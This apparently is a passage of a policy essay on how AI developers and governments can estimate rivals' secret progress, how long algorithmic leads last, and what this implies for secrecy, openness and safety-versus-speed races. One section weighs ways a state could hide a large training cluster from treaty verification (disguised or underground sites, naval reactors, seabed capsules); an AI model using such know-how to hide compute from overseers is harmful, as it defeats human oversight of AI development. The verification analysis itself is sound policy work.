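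Flyorov was right about both the existence and the subject of a secret American effort. His evidence was strong because fission had been one of the busiest topics in physics, and many scientists at different universities had stopped publishing on it at about the same time. Suppose that such a silence would occur in 90 percent of countries with a secret bomb project and 5 percent of countries without one. Observing it would then raise the probability that a country has a project from a prior of 20 percent to 82 percent.

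But nobody could tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got. Physicists in the United States had begun to withhold fission research in 1940, well before their government committed to building a bomb, and they didn't achieve a chain reaction until December 1942. Soviet spies, who had been sending British documents to Moscow since 1941, were a better source on progress.

Flyorov's method would work less well on today's AI companies, because they keep most of their training methods secret whether or not they have made a breakthrough. It could still work if one team stopped publishing on a subject while its colleagues kept publishing on other subjects.

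The Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb shows how an estimate of progress can go wrong. They had good reasons to worry. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in 1938, and the country still had Werner Heisenberg and other excellent physicists. It also controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful for reactors. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that, without firm evidence otherwise, he had to assume Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of its government and industry.

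The Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having one. The following spring, the mission found a small experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which put Germany more than two years behind the Allies.

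The Allies were right that a German uranium project existed, but they had judged its progress from what Germany was able to attempt. In 1942 German officials had decided that a bomb would probably not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept the research small. Published lists of German university lectures gave some evidence of this during the war. Rudolf Peierls, who worked on the British bomb project, looked through them and found most of the physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. This was a sensible test for a huge bomb project, which would have needed many of them elsewhere, but it was weaker evidence against a small, clever one. Groves had reasons not to rely on it when the outcome of the war was at stake.

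Analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted about how fast his factories were making missiles. American intelligence estimates in the following years allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". In September 1961 a new National Intelligence Estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The true number was about four, fewer than the United States had.

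The early estimates were wrong because they relied heavily on how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. The first Soviet missile was large and awkward to launch, so Soviet leaders built few and waited for better ones. American spy planes had found few launch sites, but this was weak evidence because they had photographed only part of the country. From August 1960, satellites photographed far more of it, including the railways that such large missiles depended on. Once the photographs were likely to show any launch sites that existed, finding almost none was strong evidence that there were almost none.

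In all three cases the observers were right that a project existed and roughly right about its subject. The two large errors were about progress, and both came from inferring what a rival was doing from what it could do. Counting chips can lead to the same error, since it would have wrongly placed Meta among the leaders at the end of 2025.

### Could a large project stay hidden?

Satellites helped to settle the argument about missiles because launch sites are large and have a recognisable shape. The same is true of big data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how easy facilities are to recognise as they get smaller. The table follows that analysis, except for the last row, which assumes the same figure of one kilowatt per chip.

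| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers on a fairly small building | One of perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Any of millions of mid-sized commercial customers |
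| 8 | 8 kilowatts | Nothing unusual | An office |

In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The amount of compute that can go undetected will also rise as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, 10 megawatts would run about four times as much compute after three years.

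This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The owner could disguise it as a factory or put it underground. Its power demand would still be a clue, since 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. But Scher and Thiergart point out that some naval reactors can produce that much electricity, so a government might not need the public grid.

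Putting the chips under the sea would be hard because it would take so many capsules. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. They estimate that it would need 150 to 200 megawatts. An undersea cable could supply that much power, and the water would cool the chips. But the larger of the two capsules that Microsoft once tested drew 240 kilowatts, so the project would need roughly 600 to 800 like it.

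Repairs would be the worst problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and engineers couldn't reach the faulty parts without raising a capsule. Sealed capsules seem to reduce some kinds of failure, but not faults in the optical connections between machines. A state could install a lot of spare equipment, at great cost.

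Once running, the capsules would be hard to detect from their heat except in shallow, calm water. They would be easier to detect during construction and maintenance. Building them takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cables. Most of those ships broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that a disguised or underground site on land is the more likely way to cheat.

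Records of who bought AI chips provide another check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a generous upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, because a cluster that large would require one owner to have nearly all the missing chips.

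Governments working together might do better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or half of what xAI was using. A hidden project of that size would have far less compute than the leaders but would still be dangerous.

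Most companies have far fewer tools. They can buy satellite images and read permits, but they can't demand electricity records, send inspectors or run spies. A rival's secret project can also be easier to hide than a secret building, because it can run among thousands of ordinary jobs in a data centre that everybody knows about.

Large projects are also harder to keep secret because more people can leak. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Kokotajlo notes that it stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If each insider independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a given year, a project with 1,000 people has a 63 percent chance of at least one leak that year, compared with 0.5 percent for a project with five people.

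### Why a small research project is harder to find

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size. Eight H100s draw about as much power as three electric kettles, less than a thousandth of what a data centre must draw for satellites to find it reliably. Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes have generally needed unusual materials or equipment, but an AI researcher with a new idea may need only a small server and some code.

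The project becomes more visible when the researchers have to show that the idea works at scale. Many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements have helped large models more than small ones. A small group may therefore have to rent or borrow thousands of chips before it knows whether it has found anything useful. A government could look for this. A rival company would learn less from looking if the group works inside a developer that already has a big cluster, because from the outside the test would look like any other training run.

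Scher lists ways to look for the people instead of the chips. Governments could offer rewards and protection to whistleblowers, interview researchers, search computers for records of experiments, and watch for suspicious hiring or chip rentals. He suggests using the American financial regulator's whistleblower scheme as a model. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the regulator collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A company can legally use almost none of these methods against a competitor.

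Ways of tracking rivals' work will also become less effective as AI does more of the research. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, particularly if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers. Kokotajlo expects that a future project to build AI as capable as the best human experts could restrict knowledge of its latest systems to a few teams, its leaders and its security staff. Rivals would then have little hiring to notice and few insiders who could talk.

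## How long does a technical lead last?

Larkfield, the invented firm, has found a way for a model to keep learning after its release. Its lead time is how long it has this method before the first rival has it too. A rival can end the lead by discovering the method independently or by learning it from Larkfield's staff, documents or products. Historians and economists have collected a fair amount of evidence on independent discovery but much less on leaks, because a company may not know it has lost a secret, and has reasons to keep quiet if it does.

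### How often do people make the same discovery?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* reports that in most cases the inventors succeeded within the same decade as each other. An invention matched nine years later could therefore be on the list, but a nine-year lead in AI would be enormous.

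The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples". According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are multiples in principle, and that those with a single discoverer need a special explanation. He suggested that someone else would have made the same discovery, but stopped when the first discoverer published. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton supported this by pointing to how much scientists worry about coming second.

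Merton (1963) pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many other people worked on the problem and failed. So nobody can say how many competent scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if few enough people are working on a problem, the discovery may be "anything but inevitable".

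Luck could also produce many multiples. Suppose that many people try to find each idea, and each has a small, independent chance of success. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is μ, the chance that exactly *k* people succeed is

P(*k*) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) ÷ *k*!

In a Poisson distribution with an average of one discoverer per idea, about 368 ideas in every 1,000 have no discoverer, 368 have one, 184 have two and 80 have three or more. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, reports that this distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He later analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained the results best, followed by the theory that discoveries happen when the times are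 ripe for them.

Simonton concluded that many possible discoveries are never made. This is less certain than his model's fit to the data suggests, because the data include only discoveries that at least two people made independently. Several models of chance fit such data equally well but give different estimates of how many discoveries nobody makes.

The example also shows why a developer shouldn't be reassured that many discoveries have a single discoverer. Of the 632 ideas that anybody finds, 368, or 58 percent, have only one discoverer. But the 1,000 ideas have 1,000 discoverers in total, and only 368 of those people are the sole discoverer of their idea. When someone makes a discovery, there is therefore a 63 percent chance that somebody else has already made it or eventually will.

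### Measured rates

Lists of famous independent discoveries can't show how common such discoveries are, so researchers have also studied whole fields. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several of these studies. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where scientists deposit almost every protein model in a shared database before publication, 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer between 1999 and 2017.

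These percentages cover all possible rivals together. If a project takes a year and the risk stays the same every year, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent, so most ideas would give their discoverers a lead of more than twenty years.

But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the structural biology data had nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. As an illustration, Clancy suggests a 10 percent chance each year that a rival finds an important idea, which lowers the chance of twenty years without a rival to 12 percent. He thinks leads last longest for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Every developer already knows that a model that kept learning would be valuable, so Larkfield should expect more competition for its method than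 for an odd trick for cleaning data.

Rivals also make fewer of the same discoveries when they stop sharing their work. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, citations to enemy papers fell by 85 percent relative to other citations, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said that, after being stumped by a problem for 20 years, he had recently asked a Soviet colleague about it and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. AI companies now keep most of their training methods secret, so their research could grow less similar too, though far more staff move between them than moved between the two sides in the Cold War.

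### When are two discoveries the same?

*Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines a multiple as a case in which people independently produce a "similar" theory, form, model or invention. Critics object that a vague enough description makes almost any two discoveries similar. The light bulb is a standard example, usually credited to Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan among others. But someone who had learned only what Swan knew could not have lit a city, because Swan's early lamps used thick carbon rods that needed a large current. Edison's thin filament needed much less, so it could run on an affordable network of wires.

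Patents give a rough idea of how much this matters. Clancy cites a sample of 1.4 million American patents. Examiners later used about 14 percent of them to reject someone else's application because it wasn't new. Many of those applicants had only claimed too much, and got a patent after narrowing their claims. Clancy estimates that at most 57 percent of such rejections made the whole application fail. Counting only these closer matches nearly halves the figure, to about 8 percent of patents that someone may have reinvented within a decade. Even the 8 percent may include ideas that applicants had knowingly copied.

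So the lists probably exaggerate how often people make the same discovery. But that doesn't mean leads last longer, because a rival can end a lead with a different method that works about as well. Larkfield would lose its lead to a different algorithm that let a model keep learning, even though a strict historian would count that algorithm as a separate invention. A rival that had the same general idea but couldn't get it to work on a large model wouldn't end the lead.

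### After o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, after keeping the work secret for about ten months. Other developers followed quickly.

| Developer | Reasoning model | Released | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
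| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3, with a reasoning mode | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

A developer may have had a working system well before its release date. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, five months before Anthropic released such a model. The rumour is not implausible. If it is true, nearly all of OpenAI's lead over Anthropic came from the months when nobody outside OpenAI knew that the method worked.

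None of these developers was fully independent of OpenAI, because all of them released their models after seeing o1. OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason step by step, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and was worth a lot of compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first runner showed it was possible.

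OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made distillation harder. Its earlier published research had favoured scoring each step of a model's reasoning during training. DeepSeek and Moonshot released their models on the same day, with papers describing a simpler approach that mainly rewarded correct final answers. DeepSeek reported that it had tried scoring individual steps and searching through many possible steps, without success, and Moonshot used neither method. The two companies used different training algorithms, and DeepSeek had published its algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out.

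They therefore seem to have worked out much of the method themselves after learning from OpenAI that one existed. They may not have worked independently of each other, since researchers at Chinese companies also talk and change jobs.

By a rough calculation, the announcement of o1 may have made each rival at least five times as likely to find the method for building a reasoning model in a given month. Suppose that ten teams could have built one, and that none did in the ten months before o1's release. That is 8.3 team-years without a success. If each team had found the method at a rate of 0.36 a year, the chance of no successes would have been only 5 percent, so the rate was probably lower. In the 165 days after the release, six of the ten succeeded, which implies a rate of about 2 a year for each team.

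This probably overstates the effect, because some teams may have had unreleased reasoning models before September 2024 and others may have been close. But even if OpenAI's announcement only doubled the rate, a developer that wanted to keep its lead would have had a good reason to delay such an announcement.

### AlphaFold 2

The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, also started with a hint from the company. Epoch AI reports that they knew the program's broad design. It took in a comparison of the target protein with related ones, used attention (a mechanism that lets a network weigh how parts of its input relate to one another), and had a component whose predictions rotated along with the molecule. The academics didn't know the exact architecture, how the program scored its errors in training, or the other training techniques.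 DeepMind published these details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own program, RoseTTAFold.

The academics therefore worked out the details independently, but not the overall plan. Their program was available within seven months, but it was less accurate than DeepMind's, so anyone who needed the best accuracy had to wait for DeepMind to publish. How long the lead lasted depends on how good a copy has to be to count.

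### Why know-how is harder to protect than a model

A frontier model's parameters are a file of perhaps several terabytes, which a company can keep on a few well-guarded servers. But Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that an algorithmic secret may take only one or a few sentences to explain. She added that such secrets often move between companies when researchers change jobs.

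In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain why some insights are harder to keep secret than others. The same insight often exists in several forms at once, so protecting one copy isn't enough. Its security depends on how complicated it is, how many staff need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from a product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but the idea of a reasoning model was obvious to anyone who used one.

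How valuable an insight is seems to have little to do with how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism behind modern language models was enormously important, yet someone could have given it away in a casual conversation. A data pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code may be worth far less but is much harder to leak by accident.

The study drew on 20 experts in AI and security, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts worried most about people, including employees who unintentionally say too much in casual conversations or conference talks. The study supports the claim that conversation matters more for leaks of insights than for leaks of model files, but the experts rated how feasible different kinds of leak were and didn't estimate how often they happen.

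### What it costs to tell fewer people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation: dividing secret work into parts and giving people access only to the parts they need. They describe five levels of security. At the second level, teams informally avoid sharing sensitive research with people who don't need it, which adds little burden. At the third, the company formally defines its compartments and controls access to them, and staff begin to notice the restrictions.

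At the fourth level, a company would limit staff's foreign travel, review what they post and publish, and let them work remotely only from approved places. At the fifth, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and all work on the protected insights would happen at secure sites, perhaps with living quarters. The limit on compartments would prevent researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress. The strictest facilities could also take years to build.

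The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary against capable states and that it would slow research down. They disagreed about whether the security was worth the delay. The study doesn't estimate how long the delay would be, so a company can't use it to calculate the right level of security.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more optimistic in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness. He claimed that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to their key secrets, but that probably only dozens at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough. He also cited trading firms, where several people had told him that an hour's conversation could destroy their employer's advantage. These firms nevertheless keep their secrets, so even a short secret doesn't always get out, although we hear more about firms that kept their advantage than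 about those that lost it.

### Staff who change employers

Researchers often moved between the leading companies in 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Several of Meta's expensive recruits also left soon after arriving, some of them for OpenAI.

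These moves show that people who know a great deal often end up at a rival, but they don't show what those people tell their new colleagues. Most of what a good researcher takes with them is general skill, which the law usually lets them use. Even somebody who never reveals a method can steer a new team away from ideas that failed at the old company. Some contracts keep a researcher from joining a rival for 6 to 12 months, which helps the old company a little, because an insight with a lead of eight months may have lost much of its value by the time the researcher starts.

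Court cases reveal only a small part of what leaks. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding guilty of taking large amounts of confidential information from Google in 2022 and 2023. Toner describes him as the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of the material concerned Google's AI chips, so the case is weak evidence about leaks of training methods. More than two years passed between the theft and the verdict, far longer than most AI leads last.

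Apple has sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI extracted confidential information from people it was considering hiring. OpenAI employs more than 400 former Apple staff. The allegation is so far unproven, and Apple is better known for devices than for frontier models. We can't infer from this case how often researchers take a training insight to a rival.

### One formula for both routes

Suppose that *N* rival teams are each likely to find an insight independently at a rate of *m* a year, and that *n* insiders each leak it to a rival at a rate of *q* a year. If these events are independent and the rates stay constant, the rates add up. The expected time until the first of them happens is

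expected lead time = 1 ÷ (*Nm* + *nq*)

The inputs below are invented. Larkfield has ten rivals, and each independently discovers Larkfield's method at a rate of 0.1 a year, which is roughly a 10 percent chance in any one year. Larkfield also has 100 insiders, and each leaks the method at a rate of 0.005 a year. That rate would be right if a tenth of them left for a rival every year and one in twenty of those who left passed the method on. Together, the rivals discover the method at a rate of 1 a year and the insiders leak it at a rate of 0.5 a year. The combined rate is 1.5 a year, so the expected lead is 1 ÷ 1.5 years, or 8 months.

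| Case | Independent discovery, per year | Leaks, per year | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rivals, 100 insiders | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8 months |
| Half as many insiders | 1.0 | 0.25 | 9.6 months |
| No leaks at all | 1.0 | 0 | 12 months |
| Twice as many rivals | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.8 months |
| 2,000 insiders | 1.0 | 10 | 1.1 months |
| All rivals together at 10 percent a year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 months |

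In the first case, two-thirds of leads end because rivals discover the idea independently, so perfect secrecy would add only four months to the expected lead. In the last case, which uses Clancy's illustrative rate for important ideas, five-sixths end through leaks, and perfect secrecy would extend the expected lead from 20 months to ten years. Secrecy therefore extends a lead most when rivals are unlikely to find the idea themselves. Larkfield can count its insiders but has to guess the other three inputs.

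Leads also vary widely, and most are shorter than the average. With an expected lead of 8 months, half of all leads end within 5.5 months and almost a third within three, while one in twenty lasts more than two years.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula also works when rivals differ in ability, if *Nm* is replaced by the sum of their separate rates. Suppose one excellent team has a rate of 0.55 and nine others have 0.05 each. The total is still 1 a year, but more than half of it comes from a single rival. Merton similarly argued that one scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of other scientists. Larkfield would therefore learn more from identifying its strongest rival than from an exact count of all ten.

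The rivals are also not independent, since they read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire the same people. If an idea is easy for one of them to find, it is easy for all of them. Suppose the true rate per team is equally likely to be 0.19, for an easy idea, or 0.01, for a hard one, which still averages 0.1. The expected lead is then 5 months for an easy idea and 20 for a hard one. The average of the two is 12.5 months, up from 8, because leads on hard ideas can last a very long time. But the typical (median) lead rises only from about 5.5 to 6.4 months.

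The rates may also rise over time, as growing knowledge in the field and AI agents doing more of the research make a missing idea easier to find. If each rival's rate started at 0.1 and doubled every year, Larkfield's expected lead would fall from 8 months to about 6.3. But a rival also needs time to use what it has learned. If it took three months to turn a leak into a working system, the expected lead would be 8.9 months.

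The holder's own announcement probably changes rivals' rates the most. Suppose Larkfield launches a product after six months if it is still ahead, and the launch raises each rival's rate from 0.1 to 2, as the rough calculation for o1 suggested. Its expected lead would then be only about 4.5 months. Partial leaks can have a similar effect. If an employee reveals that the method works, but not how, the lead doesn't end, but rivals have a reason to look for the method.

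Cutting the number of insiders can also slow the holder's own research. Aschenbrenner considers security measures that slow research by 10 percent. At that rate Larkfield would lose about one month of progress over 9.6 months, while halving its insiders adds 1.6 months to the expected lead. The measures look worthwhile on these numbers, but the slowdown might affect all of Larkfield's research, while the longer lead protects only one method.

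Finally, an insight can lose its value before any rival has it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that its shelf life also depends on when something better replaces it. The replacement can come from a company that knows nothing about the original insight. If better methods arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year, the expected time for which Larkfield's method is both exclusive and useful falls from 8 months to 6.

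## What do the estimates imply for secrecy, racing and agreements?

Larkfield now has to decide whether to publish its method for letting a model keep learning. If it keeps the method secret, its expected lead is 8 months with ten rivals. The same formula gives 17 months with two rivals and about two months with fifty. The drawbacks of secrecy barely depend on the number of rivals. Outsiders can't look for dangers in a method they have never seen, and other developers can't use what Larkfield has learned about making it safe. So secrecy makes much more sense for a developer with few capable rivals.

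The relevant number also depends on what Larkfield hides. Perhaps ten organisations could soon assemble the chips for a serious attempt to lead, so a method that works only at that scale has few possible users. Many more people could discover a trick that works on eight chips. Anyone with enough chips to run a finished model could use a stolen copy, even if they could never have trained the model themselves.

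### The arguments about openness

In 2017, when the leading developers still published much of their research, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that publishing code and methods would make the final stages of the race closer. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them end up near the front. A developer with a small lead then risks losing it if it pauses. In Bostrom's example, a safety measure takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works, so a developer five months ahead would lose its lead by doing that work.

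He also thought a larger group would be more likely to include somebody reckless. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two developers, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten.

Bostrom still favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and governance, though he had mixed views on openness about capabilities. He thought a team could fool itself about safety more easily than about capability, because feedback on capability is more objective, so outsiders might help more with safety than with performance. He thought the timing mattered for code and methods, because anything published long before AI becomes dangerous will have spread by then anyway.

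One answer to Bostrom's worry about a larger group is that hardly anybody can use a published frontier method, because few organisations have enough chips. A university, for example, still wouldn't have 600,000 H100-equivalents. But publication would narrow the gaps between the organisations that do have the chips, and a method that saves compute could help others catch up.

Kokotajlo now favours openness, which he used to think was dangerous. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, he argues that if a company secretly builds AI as capable as the best human experts, only a few dozen people will be responsible for working out whether they can trust it. In his view, a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously, and will be tempted to use the system to gain power. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower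 to the safety problem. He thinks it would have few downsides, because rivals are already racing about as hard as they can and the Chinese government will find out anyway.

The response to o1 is evidence against the claim about rivals, who were already working hard but still seem to have sped up after OpenAI's announcement. A company working at full speed can still move its best people to an idea once it knows the idea will work. Kokotajlo's claim about China rests largely on the Soviet Union's success in spying on the Manhattan Project, and he says he isn't confident in his view.

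His proposals partly avoid this problem because they don't involve publishing training methods. A company would post its best internal test scores, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, and publish its reasons for thinking those models are safe. It would keep the models' parameters away from terrorists.

Aschenbrenner makes the security case for withholding in Situational Awareness. He argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, including perhaps six extra months to make sure that a very capable system does what its developers intend, but that a lead of one or two months would not. He also thinks stolen methods could be worth as much to China as a cluster ten times larger. A company may resist security measures that slow it by 10 percent, because its competitors would gain, but he argues that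 the United States would be better off if every company accepted them.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is a measurement of graphite. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably be used in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made an incorrect measurement that seemed to rule graphite out. The German project had no published figure to compare with his, and pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the project. That is probably too strong, since German officials had other reasons to keep the work small. But it is a good example of how much withholding one result can matter when few teams are able to check it.

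Secrecy can't produce a lead of one or two years, however, if rivals can find the same methods themselves. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were only about three to six months behind the best American ones, although American companies had kept most of their training methods secret. Leaks may partly explain why the gap was so small, in which case better security would help, but nobody knows how much they contributed. A longer lead also improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work.

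These arguments are partly about different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Larkfield could hide its training method and still let outsiders test the resulting model. It could also delay the model's release. AI Frontiers suggests using the months before a release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar compromise for open-weight models, where the degree of openness depends on a risk assessment, but it found no commonly adopted standard for deciding this.

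Given how many organisations and people are estimated to be able to build frontier AI in 2026, hiding a training method probably delays competitors by a few months and does little to reduce scrutiny if outsiders can test the model. Hiding a dangerous capability is harder to justify, because others can't prepare for a capability they don't know about.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

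*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

Each team values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

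Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each has less chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

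The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to an example with *e* = 1 and μ = 4. Setting μ to 4 means the strongest possible team's advantage over the weakest is four times what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
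| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every column of the table. So does giving teams more information, though this matters much less with ten teams than with two. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, even a strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind.

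Neither result always holds. When teams are less hostile (*e* = 0.5) and know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because a weak team is less likely to win against four others. With ten teams, the risk rises to 34 percent. When *e* is still 0.5 but capability matters little (μ = 1), two teams that know everything about each other have a 42 percent risk, compared with 56 percent if each knows only its own capability.

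These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure μ or *e* for real developers. The model has a single race with a single winner, whereas in AI so far the lead has changed hands several times and the losers have carried on. It also leaves out customers, who might abandon a developer with a bad safety record.

The model treats all teams as equally likely to be strong, so it would be wrong to set *n*, the number of teams, at ten by counting every developer within a year of the frontier. In 2026, two or three is more reasonable for a race that ends within months, though ten may be right for one that lasts several years.

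### What luck changes

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied a race between two states in which luck also matters. If one state's capability minus its safety exceeds the other's by a gap *d*, it wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a gap of 0.1, the stronger state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 99 percent if *m* is 50.

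They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to decide the winner. Information can make a race safer or more dangerous, since two states may relax if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer below it. So Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information applies mainly when small leads decide the race.

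Decisiveness can change as a technology develops. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates were much better, and the American and British governments were confident that money would bring results. AI is probably more decisive when developers scale up a known method than when success depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

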